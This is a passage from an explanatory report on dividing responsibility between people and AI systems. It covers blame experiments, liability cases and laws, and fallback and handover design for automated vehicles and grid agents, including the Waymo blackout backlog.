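A laboratory experiment showed how this can mislead. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019), 60 students acted as quality inspectors. They saw rectangles of varying length and had to reject the "defective" ones, which tended to be longer, with advice from a system that flagged items in red or green. For half the students, good and defective items were more alike, which made the task harder. Each student worked with both an accurate system, which classified 87% of items correctly, and a less accurate one, which classified 69% correctly.

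Students with the harder task and the accurate system would have contributed 12% if they had used the advice as well as possible. They contributed 46%, and did worse than the system would have done alone. In this case, a company that raised its inspectors' share, perhaps to prove that humans were in control, would have ended up with more mistakes.

The measure also divides the outcome between the user and the machine, so the machine's share includes the part played by the people behind it. If the operator's share is 8%, the developers, the supplier and the managers who set the limits must answer for the other 92%, since the agent can't, and the formula doesn't show how to divide it among them. The measure further assumes that the user's and the machine's behavior is stable over time, which is doubtful if an operator is learning or getting tired.

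Nor can an average over many cases settle who caused one particular blackout. For single events, Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, propose two further measures. One compares what the person should have believed, given everything she knew, with what she would have believed from the machine's information alone and from her own alone. Suppose an overload and a false alarm were equally likely at the start. The agent's data alone would put the chance of an overload at 90%, the operator's own observations alone would put it at 30%, and the two together put it at about 79%. That is much closer to the agent's figure, so her share of the combined judgement is only about 23%. (The calculation uses the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are.)

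The other measure rates how reasonable her action was. If *U* is the expected benefit of what she did and *U*\* that of the best available action, the score is *e*^(*U* − *U*\*), which is 1 for the best action and falls towards zero for worse ones. This is closer to what an inquiry needs to establish, because it judges the decision by the information available when she made it rather than by the outcome. But the score depends on the scale someone chooses for benefits. An action that was €1,000 worse than the best one scores 0.37 if benefits are in thousands of euros and almost zero if they are in hundreds. An inquiry could use such a score to compare operators who faced similar situations, but it would be rash to discipline anyone because of it.

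### How people assign blame

Formulas matter less in court or in a newspaper than people's sense of fairness, which several experiments have measured. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) studied how people judge themselves. They analysed the answers of 274 people who supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten short flights. In each flight the drone ran into trouble, such as bad weather or a broken camera, and the participant had up to seven seconds to pick one of six actions or reject them all. An AI system greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on the group.

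In the last flight, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated how responsible they, the system and its developer were. Those left with a single action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six, and these three groups did not differ significantly from each other. The single-action group also made better and faster decisions, because the AI always left the correct action available when there was one.

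Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options without weakening people's sense of responsibility, as long as a meaningful choice remains. But in the last flight, where nobody could have prevented the crash, people with two useless options felt about as responsible as people with six. Their sense of responsibility seems to have depended on having something to choose between, whether or not the choice could change the outcome. A company could exploit this by giving its operators a second button that does nothing useful. Faas and colleagues warn against such pseudo-choices. In their study, the option to reject every action was a pseudo-choice because it could not save the drone, and participants used it in fewer than 2% of decisions.

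Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ between the groups. According to the abstract, the same was true of the AI system, but the detailed results show that people with one option rated its responsibility differently from people with six. The participants were not trained drone supervisors, and no real drone crashed. A professional who had to face an injured person's family might feel responsible however many options the screen had offered.

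Outsiders assess professionals partly by what they expect of the job. *Reciprocal trust and distrust in artificial intelligence systems* (Maggetti, 2026) summarises experiments in which people blamed a judge more for a sentencing mistake if the judge had used AI advice, even when the judge made the final decision. Maggetti suggests that the public expects judges to think independently and regards the AI as an unaccountable outside influence.

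Judgments of doctors depend more on whether they followed the AI's advice. The legal scholars Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer gave about 2,000 American adults stories in which a doctor received treatment advice from an AI and the patient was harmed. When the AI had recommended the standard treatment, participants judged doctors more favourably if they had accepted the advice than if they had rejected it. Rejecting advice to use an unusual treatment did not protect doctors in the same way. In a 2025 experiment by Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues, mock jurors considered a radiologist who had missed a brain haemorrhage. About 56% sided with the patient when the radiologist had worked without AI, and 50% did when the AI had also missed the haemorrhage, a difference that may be due to chance. When the AI had detected the haemorrhage and the radiologist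 had disagreed, 73% sided with the patient.

These were short written cases, and real jurors hear experts and deliberate. Still, a radiologist who knows of such results has a reason to follow the AI even when she thinks it is wrong. If she overrules it and it was right, the record of its advice will be evidence against her, whereas if she follows it and it was wrong, she can point to that advice in her defense. A hospital that relies on its radiologists to catch the AI's mistakes should therefore protect those who overrule it for good reasons, even if they turn out to be wrong.

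### Dividing the burden after the harm

Courts usually have to divide responsibility after the damage is done, with no prior agreement on how to divide it. *Benavides v. Tesla* ended with responsibility divided by percentage. In April 2019, a driver in Key Largo, Florida, was using Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that steers and controls speed but requires the driver to stay attentive. He dropped his phone and reached for it. His foot was on the accelerator when the car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend.

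The driver admitted he had not been paying attention, and he settled with the plaintiffs separately. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla was also at fault because it let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and encouraged them to trust it too much. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the fault to the driver and 33% to Tesla. It set compensatory damages at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. Tesla asked the judge to throw out the verdict or order a new trial and said it would appeal.

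The jury avoided both errors described above. It did not treat the driver as a crumple zone or excuse him because a company had designed the system. But the verdict took more than six years, and one jury's division of fault gives other drivers and manufacturers little idea of what they will owe. The punitive damages also show how far legal liability can depart from causal contribution. Tesla was assigned a third of the fault but held liable for about $243 million, most of it as punishment.

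*Moffatt v. Air Canada* was a much smaller case with a simpler answer. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the airline's website chatbot told him he could buy a ticket immediately and claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. Air Canada refused to pay because its actual policy did not allow claims after travel. It argued that the chatbot was in effect a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on the website.

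In February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected both arguments. It found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, and that customers had no reason to know that one page was more reliable than another. The tribunal awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. Its decisions do not bind other courts, but the opposite rule would be hard to defend. If a company could pass liability to its software, it would gain by automating the statements it did not want to be responsible for.

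### Dividing it in advance

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 settles much of the division of responsibility before any accident happens. The government planned to bring it fully into force in the second half of 2027. A company must take responsibility for how each type of self-driving vehicle drives. While the vehicle drives itself, the person in the driving seat, called the "user-in-charge", cannot be guilty of offences that arise from how it drives, such as speeding or running a red light. The user-in-charge remains responsible for other things, such as insurance and making sure children wear seat belts.

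If the vehicle breaks traffic rules, regulators pursue the company, which can be fined or lose its authorisation. The company also commits a crime if it withholds safety information or gives false information. Under the earlier Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the vehicle's insurer pays an injured person without waiting for any of these proceedings, and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, including the manufacturer.

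The vehicle can issue a "transition demand", a request that the user take control. The user keeps her immunity for a set transition period, then takes on the legal responsibilities of a driver, even if she has not touched the wheel. The vehicle must still be able to deal safely with a user who fails to respond.

This is much clearer than asking a jury to apportion fault years later, and it matches responsibility to authority before and after the handover. It also matches responsibility to ability only if the transition period is long enough. If ten seconds are enough for the driver to find the controls but not to understand the traffic, the law will again make her a crumple zone, responsible for a situation she can't yet manage.

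The European Union has taken a different approach, focusing on the product rather than the driver. Its new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for harm caused by defects in their products, and the victim does not have to show that the manufacturer was careless. The directive expressly covers software, and therefore AI systems. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. The new rules will cover products placed on the market after that date, and older products will stay under the previous directive, from 1985.

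Several of its provisions bear directly on Matthias's argument. When courts decide whether a product is defective, they must consider its ability to keep learning after its sale, so a manufacturer can't escape liability merely by pointing out that the machine taught itself. The manufacturer also can't rely on the product having been sound when it was sold if the defect came from a later update under its control. If a manufacturer refuses to hand over evidence after a court orders it to, the court will presume that the product was defective. A court can also presume a defect, or a link between the defect and the harm, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be true.

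Under the directive, if a defective agent and a careless operator together cause an injury, the operator's carelessness also does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim. The manufacturer and operator can argue afterwards about who reimburses whom.

But the directive covers only some harms, mainly death, injury, damage to private property and loss of personal data. It would not have helped Moffatt, who lost only money. The grid company could not use it to claim for a ruined battery, and the shopkeeper could not claim for freezers she used only for her business. A separate directive on AI liability would have made claims based on fault easier, but the European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. The EU's AI Act sets duties for providers and users of high-risk systems but creates no general right to compensation, so people will still depend on contracts and national law for many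 losses.

### What makes accountability real

These rules all determine who pays, but they do less to give any particular person a reason to prevent the harm, because a large company can pay damages without anyone in it changing what they do. The financial sector has tried to deal with this since the 2008 banking crisis, when it was often impossible to establish which executive had been in charge of what.

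Under Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which has applied to banks since 2016 and later spread to most other financial firms, every senior manager has a written statement of her responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in her area, regulators can penalise her personally, but only if they show that she failed to take the steps a person in her position could reasonably have taken. Parliament first planned to make managers prove that they had taken those steps, but dropped the idea before the regime began.

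A manager can be held personally responsible for a system that others built, as happened at TSB. In April 2018, the bank moved its customers' records to a new computer platform built by a supplier, and many of its 5.2 million customers could not reach their accounts. In 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, the bank's former chief information officer, £81,620. He had accepted the supplier's assurance that the platform was ready without making sure that the bank checked it properly, though he had not written the software or caused the faults. His fine was in addition to the £48.65 million that regulators had already fined the bank.

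A manager can answer for an AI agent without approving each of its decisions, provided she is named as the person responsible and had the information to foresee the problem, enough time to act on it and the power to change the outcome. If she lacked any of these last three, she would be taking the blame for a failure she could not have prevented.

The operator on shift fails the test for the 14:03 discharge because, although she learned of it as it happened, the company's rules did not let her stop it. The head of system operations might pass. She approved the 50-megawatt limit, receives a monthly audit of how often the agent leaves too little in reserve, and can lower the limit the same day. It was too late for her to prevent the discharge at 14:03, but she could have done so a week earlier, when she had time to think. The operator answers for the gas plant, provided she had the twelve minutes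 it needs.

The company can test such an assignment before anything goes wrong by taking an old incident, giving the named manager only the reports she would have had at the time, and seeing whether she spots the problem and has the authority to fix it. If the audit reaches her three months late, or only the supplier can change the limit, naming her in the document achieves little.

Regulators have fined few senior managers under the finance rules, so it is hard to know whether the rules have made managers more careful or mainly better at documenting their care. Similar rules for AI decisions would have the same weakness. Model updates are also a problem, because a manager cannot fairly answer for the effects of a change she does not know the supplier has made. Either the contract must require the supplier to warn her in time to test the new version, or someone at the supplier must be the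 named person for that part of the decision.

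## What happens when the AI has to hand over?

The manager who sets an agent's limits won't be in the control room when the agent reaches one. Suppose the grid company's agent is relieving an overloaded line when a communications fault cuts off its data on the circuit breakers. With the line still heating up, either a person or another machine has to take over the agent's part of the decision, or the system has to reach a safe state, where it can wait without causing serious harm.

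A takeover is a transfer of control from the AI to a person during operation. It is usually more urgent than a deferral because the AI has already started to act.

### The parts of a fallback

A fallback plan has to settle seven points. For the loss of breaker data, the company might settle them like this:

| Part | The company's rule |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Breaker data more than a minute old |
| Detector | A separate program that checks the age of the data |
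| Receiver | The operator on shift, then her deputy |
| Time allowed | Three minutes |
| In the meantime | The agent continues any battery discharge in progress but starts nothing new |
| Safe state | No switching, and batteries idle, provided no line is overloaded |
| Return of authority | Data current for ten minutes, cause found, and the operator agrees |

The detector should be separate from the agent because an agent can fail without detecting the failure. A car whose cameras miss a lorry won't ask the driver for help avoiding it, so a takeover plan protects only against failures that something detects. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and other physical machines, recommends keeping the fastest protections, such as limits on force, independent of the AI that plans the task. It also recommends that machines keep enough power in reserve for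 their fallback. By the same reasoning, the agent should not drain the battery if the operator would need it after a takeover.

### Time to harm and time to react

A handover to a person can prevent harm only if

*T* > *d* + *a* + *o* + *m*,

where *T* is the time until the harm occurs, *d* the time to detect the problem, *a* the time to alert the person, *o* the time she needs to orient herself and *m* the time her action needs to work.

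Suppose a car is driving itself at 110 km/h and its sensors detect a stationary lorry 250 metres ahead, which leaves 8.2 seconds before impact. The car takes half a second to recognise the lorry and another half-second to alert the driver, who needs seven seconds to look up from her phone and understand the situation. By then, the car has travelled 244 metres. It needs another 67 metres to stop, even with hard braking, so it hits the lorry.

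The car could have stopped without her by braking fairly gently, at 2 m/s², from the moment it recognised the lorry. Even when the system cannot solve the whole problem, slowing down gives the person more time. The system's actions before she takes over can therefore matter more than how quickly she reacts.

The condition also applies when one machine takes over from another. ISO 26262, a safety standard for the electronics in road vehicles, rates hazards partly by how easily a driver could avoid the harm. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) proposes an equivalent for driverless vehicles, based on whether a backup system can bring the vehicle to a safe stop within the "fault-tolerant time interval", roughly the time between a fault and the danger it creates. Manufacturers would report separate times for detecting the fault,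 starting the manoeuvre and completing it, as well as where the vehicle stopped.

The proposal, which comes partly from engineers at the self-driving lorry company Torc Robotics, also compares the fallback a manufacturer designed with the one a vehicle can achieve in a given place. For example, a lorry designed to pull onto the hard shoulder can't do so where roadworks block it. Shinde and colleagues would rate each fallback by the lowest success rate that is plausible given the test results, so a short run of successes would not earn a high rating.

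### Who has to act when the automation stops

The J3016 standard from SAE International, an engineering organisation, defines the levels of driving automation from 0 to 5. It calls steering, braking, accelerating and monitoring the road the "dynamic driving task". The fallback for this task begins when the automation fails or leaves the conditions it was designed for. A person or the automation then either continues driving or brings the vehicle to a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash.

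At Level 3, the automation drives, but a "fallback-ready user" must take over when it issues a takeover request. At Level 4, the automation must be able to reach a minimal risk condition by itself. Someone could therefore sleep in a Level 4 car while it drives, but not in a Level 3 car.

UN Regulation 157 sets legal requirements for one type of Level 3 system, which keeps a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads. It originally allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h, and an amendment that took effect in 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h. When the driver needs to take over, the system issues a transition demand, continues driving and escalates the warning within four seconds. If the driver does not respond, the car starts a minimum-risk manoeuvre, but no sooner than ten seconds after the demand unless there is a severe fault. It puts on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, normally braking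 no harder than 4 m/s². The system then switches off, and the driver cannot reactivate it without restarting the vehicle.

When a problem is predictable, such as the end of the motorway, the car has to issue the demand early enough to stop before that point even if the driver does nothing. At 110 km/h, it covers 306 metres during the ten seconds and another 117 metres while braking at 4 m/s², so the demand has to come at least about 420 metres beforehand. The car can't give that much notice of a lorry it has only just detected, so the regulation requires it to keep driving during the transition and to brake in an emergency.

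### Hands on the wheel

Ten seconds seems generous by the usual measure of takeover time, which runs from the demand to take over until the driver brakes, steers or otherwise resumes control. *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving*, a meta-analysis of 129 studies by Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues (2019), found an average of just under three seconds. Drivers took longer when they were holding a device or looking away from the road, when the situation was less urgent, and when they had not yet experienced a takeover in the experiment.

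Some drivers take much longer than average to resume control. In Eriksson and Stanton's *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), 26 people took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control of a simulated car at about 110 km/h when nothing dangerous was happening. The slowest might have been faster in an emergency, but a plan based on a three-second average would leave them far too little time.

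Drivers can also have their hands on the wheel before they understand the traffic. In *How Much Time Do Drivers Need to Obtain Situation Awareness?*, Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) showed 34 people animated scenes of a three-lane road lasting between 1 and 20 seconds. They then placed the surrounding cars on a plan of the road and estimated their relative speeds. Their placements improved as scenes lengthened to about 7 to 12 seconds, while their speed estimates were still improving at 20 seconds.

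To brake in her own lane, a driver mainly needs to know that something is in front of her. To change lanes, she also needs to know how fast the car behind is approaching, which she may not have worked out after ten seconds. A manufacturer should therefore use a longer orientation time, *o*, for problems that the driver can solve only by changing lanes.

A quick takeover is not necessarily a good one. In *"Take Over!"*, Gold and colleagues (2013) gave drivers either five or seven seconds' warning of an obstacle. Drivers with less warning decided faster, but their takeovers were generally worse. Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to Manual*, found that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their steering after the automation switched off. A manufacturer that measured only how soon drivers touched the wheel would miss both problems.

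Most of this evidence comes from simulators, where participants face no real danger and usually know they will have to take over. An owner whose car has driven itself without trouble for months may be slower. The exact times are uncertain, but it is well established that drivers take control before they fully understand the situation.

### The new global rules

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum in Geneva adopted much broader rules for automated driving, which include vehicles with no driver to take over. The rules are not yet in force. According to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving cars*, the forum voted twice on the same requirements because the countries belong to two different agreements.

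Under the older agreement, whose 62 members recognise each other's approvals, the rules will become UN Regulation No. 185. The United Nations (2026) notified governments on 30 July that the regulation will count as adopted and take effect after six months unless more than a fifth of the members object. Blocking it would take 13 objections, which seems unlikely after a unanimous vote. The United States, Canada and China voted for the rules under the other agreement. Each is expected to start bringing them into its own law and to give notice if it cannot, according to *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) by NHTSA, the US road safety regulator.

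The rules distinguish features that rely on a fallback user from those that don't. According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the automotive company AUTOCRYPT, a car with a feature that relies on a fallback user must check that the user is ready before it transfers control. If nobody is available or the user does not respond, the car must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", the new rules' name for the safe state.

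The rules do not specify where the car should stop. Under draft guidance described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, it should end up stationary with the parking brake on, and the examples range from stopping in its lane to driving to the nearest parking space. A car stopped in its lane is far more dangerous to traffic approaching from behind at 110 km/h. SAE has proposed guidance, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), under which cars with either kind of feature would have to aim for a safe location. Leaving the choice open makes some sense, because the best place to stop depends on the fault and the road. But much then depends on how carefully regulators examine each manufacturer's safety case, the documented argument that its system is safe enough.

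### After the car has stopped

In October 2023, a car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the crash as a side impact and did not detect that she was under the car. The taxi then tried to reach a minimal risk condition by pulling over, which is reasonable after many minor collisions, and dragged her about six metres.

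In *Automated vehicles*, Kröger and Brettin (2026) list nearly 30 reasons why a car might begin a minimal-risk manoeuvre, including hardware faults, flash ice and passengers' behaviour. They stress that the resulting condition is the least risky one available and may still be dangerous. The appropriate next step depends on the reason for the manoeuvre. A car that stopped for a patch of fog may be able to continue once the fog clears, while one with a failed sensor may need a tow. If the car has lost only its backup power supply, driving slowly to a better place might be safer than staying put.

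EU rules allow a fully automated vehicle to leave the minimal risk condition only after its own checks, or a person on board or at a remote centre, confirm that the cause has gone. In Germany, a remote operator reviews the manoeuvres that the vehicle proposes and can accept one. If the vehicle requests an alternative, the operator suggests one, which the automated system must accept before carrying it out. In Switzerland, if the automation can't move the vehicle, only a driver at the scene may. Kröger and Brettin found no detailed rules on how to rejoin traffic and no rules on removing a vehicle whose fault persists.

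Remote operators have to find out why a vehicle stopped, check on its passengers and surroundings, judge whether the fault is gone, and monitor the vehicle after it starts moving again. They may have to do this suddenly, after hours with little to do, and over the same radio link whose failure caused the stop. Kröger and Brettin expect operators to make mistakes, though fewer as they gain experience, and think outside help will be essential at least in the early years.

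Some remote staff only advise. Newly Possible's *Automated Driving Roles* describes an assistant role in J3016 in which a person gives the automation information or advice so that the trip can continue, but doesn't drive or perform the fallback. A company that relies on such assistants still needs another way to get the car to safety when the automation can't drive at all.

### A person, a simpler machine or a stop

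The best fallback depends on how much time there is, how complicated the response has to be and whether waiting is safe.

| Fallback | Works best when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A person | There is time to orient, and the problem requires knowledge the machine lacks | The person may be slow, absent or busy |
| A simpler automatic system | Harm is seconds away, and a basic response is good enough | It may share the fault that disabled the main system |
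| A safe state | Waiting does little harm, and the system can get there safely | There may be no such state nearby |

A simple backup might be a separate computer that can only keep a lorry in its lane and stop it. Engineers can instead install a full duplicate that continues the journey as normal, but it does not help if both computers run the same faulty software or their shared power supply fails.

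A simpler system that takes over from the AI may still need a person. In December 2025, Germany and Britain proposed letting automated driving fall back to assisted driving, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project*. Assisted driving needs an attentive driver, so this fallback has to give the driver time to get oriented.

Some systems cannot safely stop right away. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* gives the examples of a balancing robot, which may fall over, and a platform carrying a person. A robot holding something hot may have to put it down before it stops. The overloaded power line is similar, because it disconnects at 14:20 if the agent does nothing. The company's rule of "no switching, and batteries idle" is therefore safe only on a quiet day. During an overload, the company needs another fallback, such as a basic controller that keeps the battery discharging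 at a fixed rate until the operator is ready.

A ventilator for a patient who cannot breathe unaided is a clearer case, because stopping it can cause brain damage within minutes. If a patient who had been starting her own breaths stops, many ventilators switch to a preset breathing pattern. If the machine itself fails, an alarm sounds and staff pump air into her lungs with a hand-operated bag until they can fix or replace the ventilator. A ventilator therefore needs simple backup equipment and a person close enough to use it. The same machine would be much more dangerous in a house where nobody could hear the alarm.

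An aircraft in flight also cannot stop safely. In 2009, ice crystals blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft was still flying level, but one pilot pulled the nose up until it stalled. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board. The airspeed readings had recovered within about a minute. French investigators noted that the cockpit did not clearly show that the readings disagreed, so the crew had to take over without a clear explanation of why. A basic mode that held the aircraft's attitude and engine power steady would not have needed airspeed data, and it might have given the crew time to work out what was wrong.

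Garmin's Autoland, which American regulators first certified in 2020 for some light aircraft, is a fallback for when the pilot cannot fly. It chooses an airport, broadcasts its planned landing by radio, lands and stops the engine. The safe state is an aircraft stopped on a runway, so the system has to be able to fly there and land without the pilot.

### Offer, acceptance and record

Pilots use a simple procedure to make sure that exactly one of them is flying the aircraft. The pilot who is handing over says "you have control" and keeps flying until the other replies "I have control". An AI agent can follow the same procedure.

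The agent first offers the operator a specific task, with the reason, the deadline and anything unfinished. For example, her screen might show that the line will disconnect at 14:20, that the battery is discharging at 30 megawatts and that the breaker data stopped at 14:04. The agent remains responsible for its assigned holding action until she accepts. When she accepts, the agent loses authority over that task, and both her screen and the agent's software record that she is in charge. If she hasn't accepted by the deadline, the offer goes to her deputy or the system moves to its safe state.

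The record should include when the agent offered control, when the operator accepted it, and what the operator could see at each point. Investigators can then tell whether she had three minutes or ten seconds to deal with the problem. The record also helps the next person on shift, who needs to know which tasks the agent has handed over.

It should be hard to accept a handover by accident. Under UN Regulation 157, a light touch on the steering wheel does not override the automation. But even a deliberate click does not show that the operator has understood the problem. The company could have her select the overloaded line on a map before she accepts, as long as it counts the extra seconds in the time condition. She should also be able to take control without an offer if she sees the agent doing something dangerous, since an agent that has missed its own mistake won't offer her control.

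To return authority to the agent, the operator offers the task back, and the agent's software accepts only if the breaker data are current and its other requirements are met. The ten-minute wait in the company's rule keeps authority from switching every time the connection is interrupted.

### Looking for missing transfers on paper

A company can look for gaps in these arrangements before it builds anything. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) proposes drawing the person's and the machine's activities in separate lanes, with an arrow for every interaction between them. Analysts then consider how each interaction could fail, adapt the list of failures to the application, and trace each failure's causes and effects through the diagram.

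They illustrate this with an invented AI system that recommends landing sequences to air traffic controllers. The example was inspired by a real incident in 2023, when a busy controller missed an earlier opportunity to land an aircraft that had a fuel emergency. One possible failure is that the controller cannot understand the recommendation in time. Tracing this failure forwards to its consequences shows that she may start to ignore the system altogether, or may follow recommendations she doesn't understand. Tracing it backwards leads to possible causes, such as unusual data or recommendations that change whenever the input changes slightly.

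The method concerns failures in interactions already on the diagram, but the diagram can also help to find missing transfers. Wherever the agent might stop, the grid company can look for an arrow that carries the task to someone else, another that carries the acceptance back, and a route to follow if no acceptance comes. If the diagram shows an alert going from the agent to the operator but nothing coming back, nobody has decided when the agent's authority ends or what happens if she is out of the room.

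The company can then add times to the arrows and check them against the time condition. It might also find that the alert travels over the same network as the breaker data, so the fault that triggers the handover would also block the alert. This is easy to correct on a diagram, but if the company doesn't discover it until an overload, a district could lose power.

Larwood and colleagues do not report testing whether their method finds more problems than existing safety analyses. The method's results also depend on what the analysts think to draw. A diagram with one agent and one operator can show a sound handover without indicating what would happen if twenty agents lost their data at once.

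## How does a joint system cope with events nobody planned for?

A plan for one agent to hand over to one operator can fail if many agents need help at once. This happened to driverless taxis in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power cut switched off traffic lights across the city.

### Robotaxis at dark traffic lights

On 20 December, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of the city. The self-driving car company Waymo had hundreds of cars in the affected area. Its software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but a car sometimes asks a remote employee for confirmation before going. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a surge of requests created a backlog, and cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion.

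Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution in its early days, and they had worked in smaller outages. At a city hearing in March 2026, a Waymo director said the cars had handled the early part of the blackout without much trouble, but requests overloaded the system as the blackout continued into the evening, according to The Voice of San Francisco. The company had not stopped the service immediately because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations. The power company's estimates of when the lights would come back were also too optimistic.

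The city's emergency staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires, including the substation fire. At 5:46 p.m., Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive that a car was blocking a fire engine. Waymo paused the service at 6 p.m., but messages quoted in Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) suggest that the mayor did not learn this right away.

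Waymo's data show 1,593 stoppages in the affected area. SFCTA reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but a Waymo spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco that only about 800 cars entered the area, so some must have stopped more than once.

### Reliability and resilience

Reliability is the probability that a system performs as specified, under stated conditions, for a given time. Engineers improve it by listing known faults, estimating how often each occurs, and making them rarer or adding backups. By this measure, the cars did fairly well. They stopped and asked for help when unsure, as engineers generally program such cars to do. Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon engineer who studies self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that their software did not appear to have failed and called the episode an "operational management failure".

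Resilience engineering, which the Danish safety researcher Erik Hollnagel helped found, studies how organisations keep working through surprises. In *The four cornerstones of resilience engineering*, Hollnagel writes that a resilient system can adjust before, during and after a disturbance so that it continues to perform as required. This takes the four abilities below. Hollnagel (2010) adds that a system lacking any one of them is not resilient, even if it excels at some of the others.

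| Ability | What it involves | Example for a robotaxi company |
|---|---|---|
| Respond | Dealing flexibly with regular and irregular events | Stop taking passengers and call in more remote staff |
| Monitor | Following short-term developments and threats | Track how many requests are waiting, and act before cars block streets |
| Anticipate | Looking for long-term threats and opportunities | Work out what an earthquake would do to signals, roads and phone networks together |
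| Learn | Understanding correctly what happened and why | After a small outage, check whether the procedure would work with ten times as many cars |

Waymo could clear its cars from the streets, but at 4 p.m. it was still telling reporters that the service was running. Pausing earlier with the existing technology would have required only someone who was watching the queue and had the authority to act on it.

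At the hearing, Waymo pointed out that in San Francisco its cars have 88% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers do. That figure matters a great deal for road safety, but nearly all the driving it covers took place while the traffic lights were working. *RAG*, a chapter on assessing Hollnagel's four abilities, argues that counting accidents cannot measure resilience, because resilience is something a system does rather than something it has.

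### When everyone asks at once

Suppose a company has 1,000 vehicles, and each sends a request for help once every five minutes, for a total of 200 requests a minute. A hundred staff who take 30 seconds over each request can answer 200 a minute, so they can just keep up.

If the requests are independent, their number varies little from minute to minute. The standard deviation is about 14, so a minute with 600 requests would practically never occur, and a quarter more staff would make long queues rare. But a power cut affects all the vehicles at once. If requests triple from 200 to 600 a minute, the original hundred staff fall behind by 400 requests a minute.

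A vehicle waiting for an answer sends no new requests, so the backlog grows more slowly as more vehicles stop. Each moving vehicle now sends a request every 100 seconds, so 333 moving vehicles produce the 200 requests a minute that the staff can answer. The queue therefore levels off with about 667 vehicles standing still. Each waits only a little over three minutes for its answer, but at any moment two-thirds of the fleet is blocking traffic.

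More generally, if each moving vehicle asks *a* times a minute and the staff can answer *C* requests a minute, the number of vehicles that can keep moving is at most about

*C*/*a*.

This formula does not include fleet size, so if the company doubled its fleet to 2,000 without hiring anyone, the extra thousand vehicles would end up standing still. The real outcome would probably be worse, because a confusing junction takes longer to assess. If each answer took 45 seconds, only about 222 vehicles could keep moving.

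Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). These agents answer requests and do not watch the cars continuously, so the ratio may be fine on an ordinary day. A city can't work out whether it would be enough in a blackout without knowing how often the cars ask for help. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that Waymo and six other companies all refused to disclose how often their remote staff step in, and that no federal standards govern this work.

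A company can hire more staff, help them answer faster or, as Waymo has done, reduce the number of requests. In a regional outage, Waymo can now message the whole fleet so that cars at dark signals "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", its product director told the hearing, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). This works for a fleet of any size, but one mistaken message could mislead every car at once, for instance by sending them through junctions where police are directing traffic.

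Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to make sure companies have backup remote operations for catastrophic failures, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). Backup operations would cost more than a software update, but they could also help with events that no prewritten message covers.

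### How systems run out of room to adapt

David Woods, one of the researchers behind Joint Activity Testing, uses the term "graceful extensibility" for a system's ability to stretch when events push it to the limit of what it can handle. Its opposite is brittleness, a sudden collapse at that limit. Surfing Complexity's *Dealing with new kinds of trouble* (2021) explains the idea with operators who face a completely new kind of failure and have to work out what to do on the spot, changing the system while it is running. If they succeed, the people in the system have enabled it to cope with something its designers never considered.

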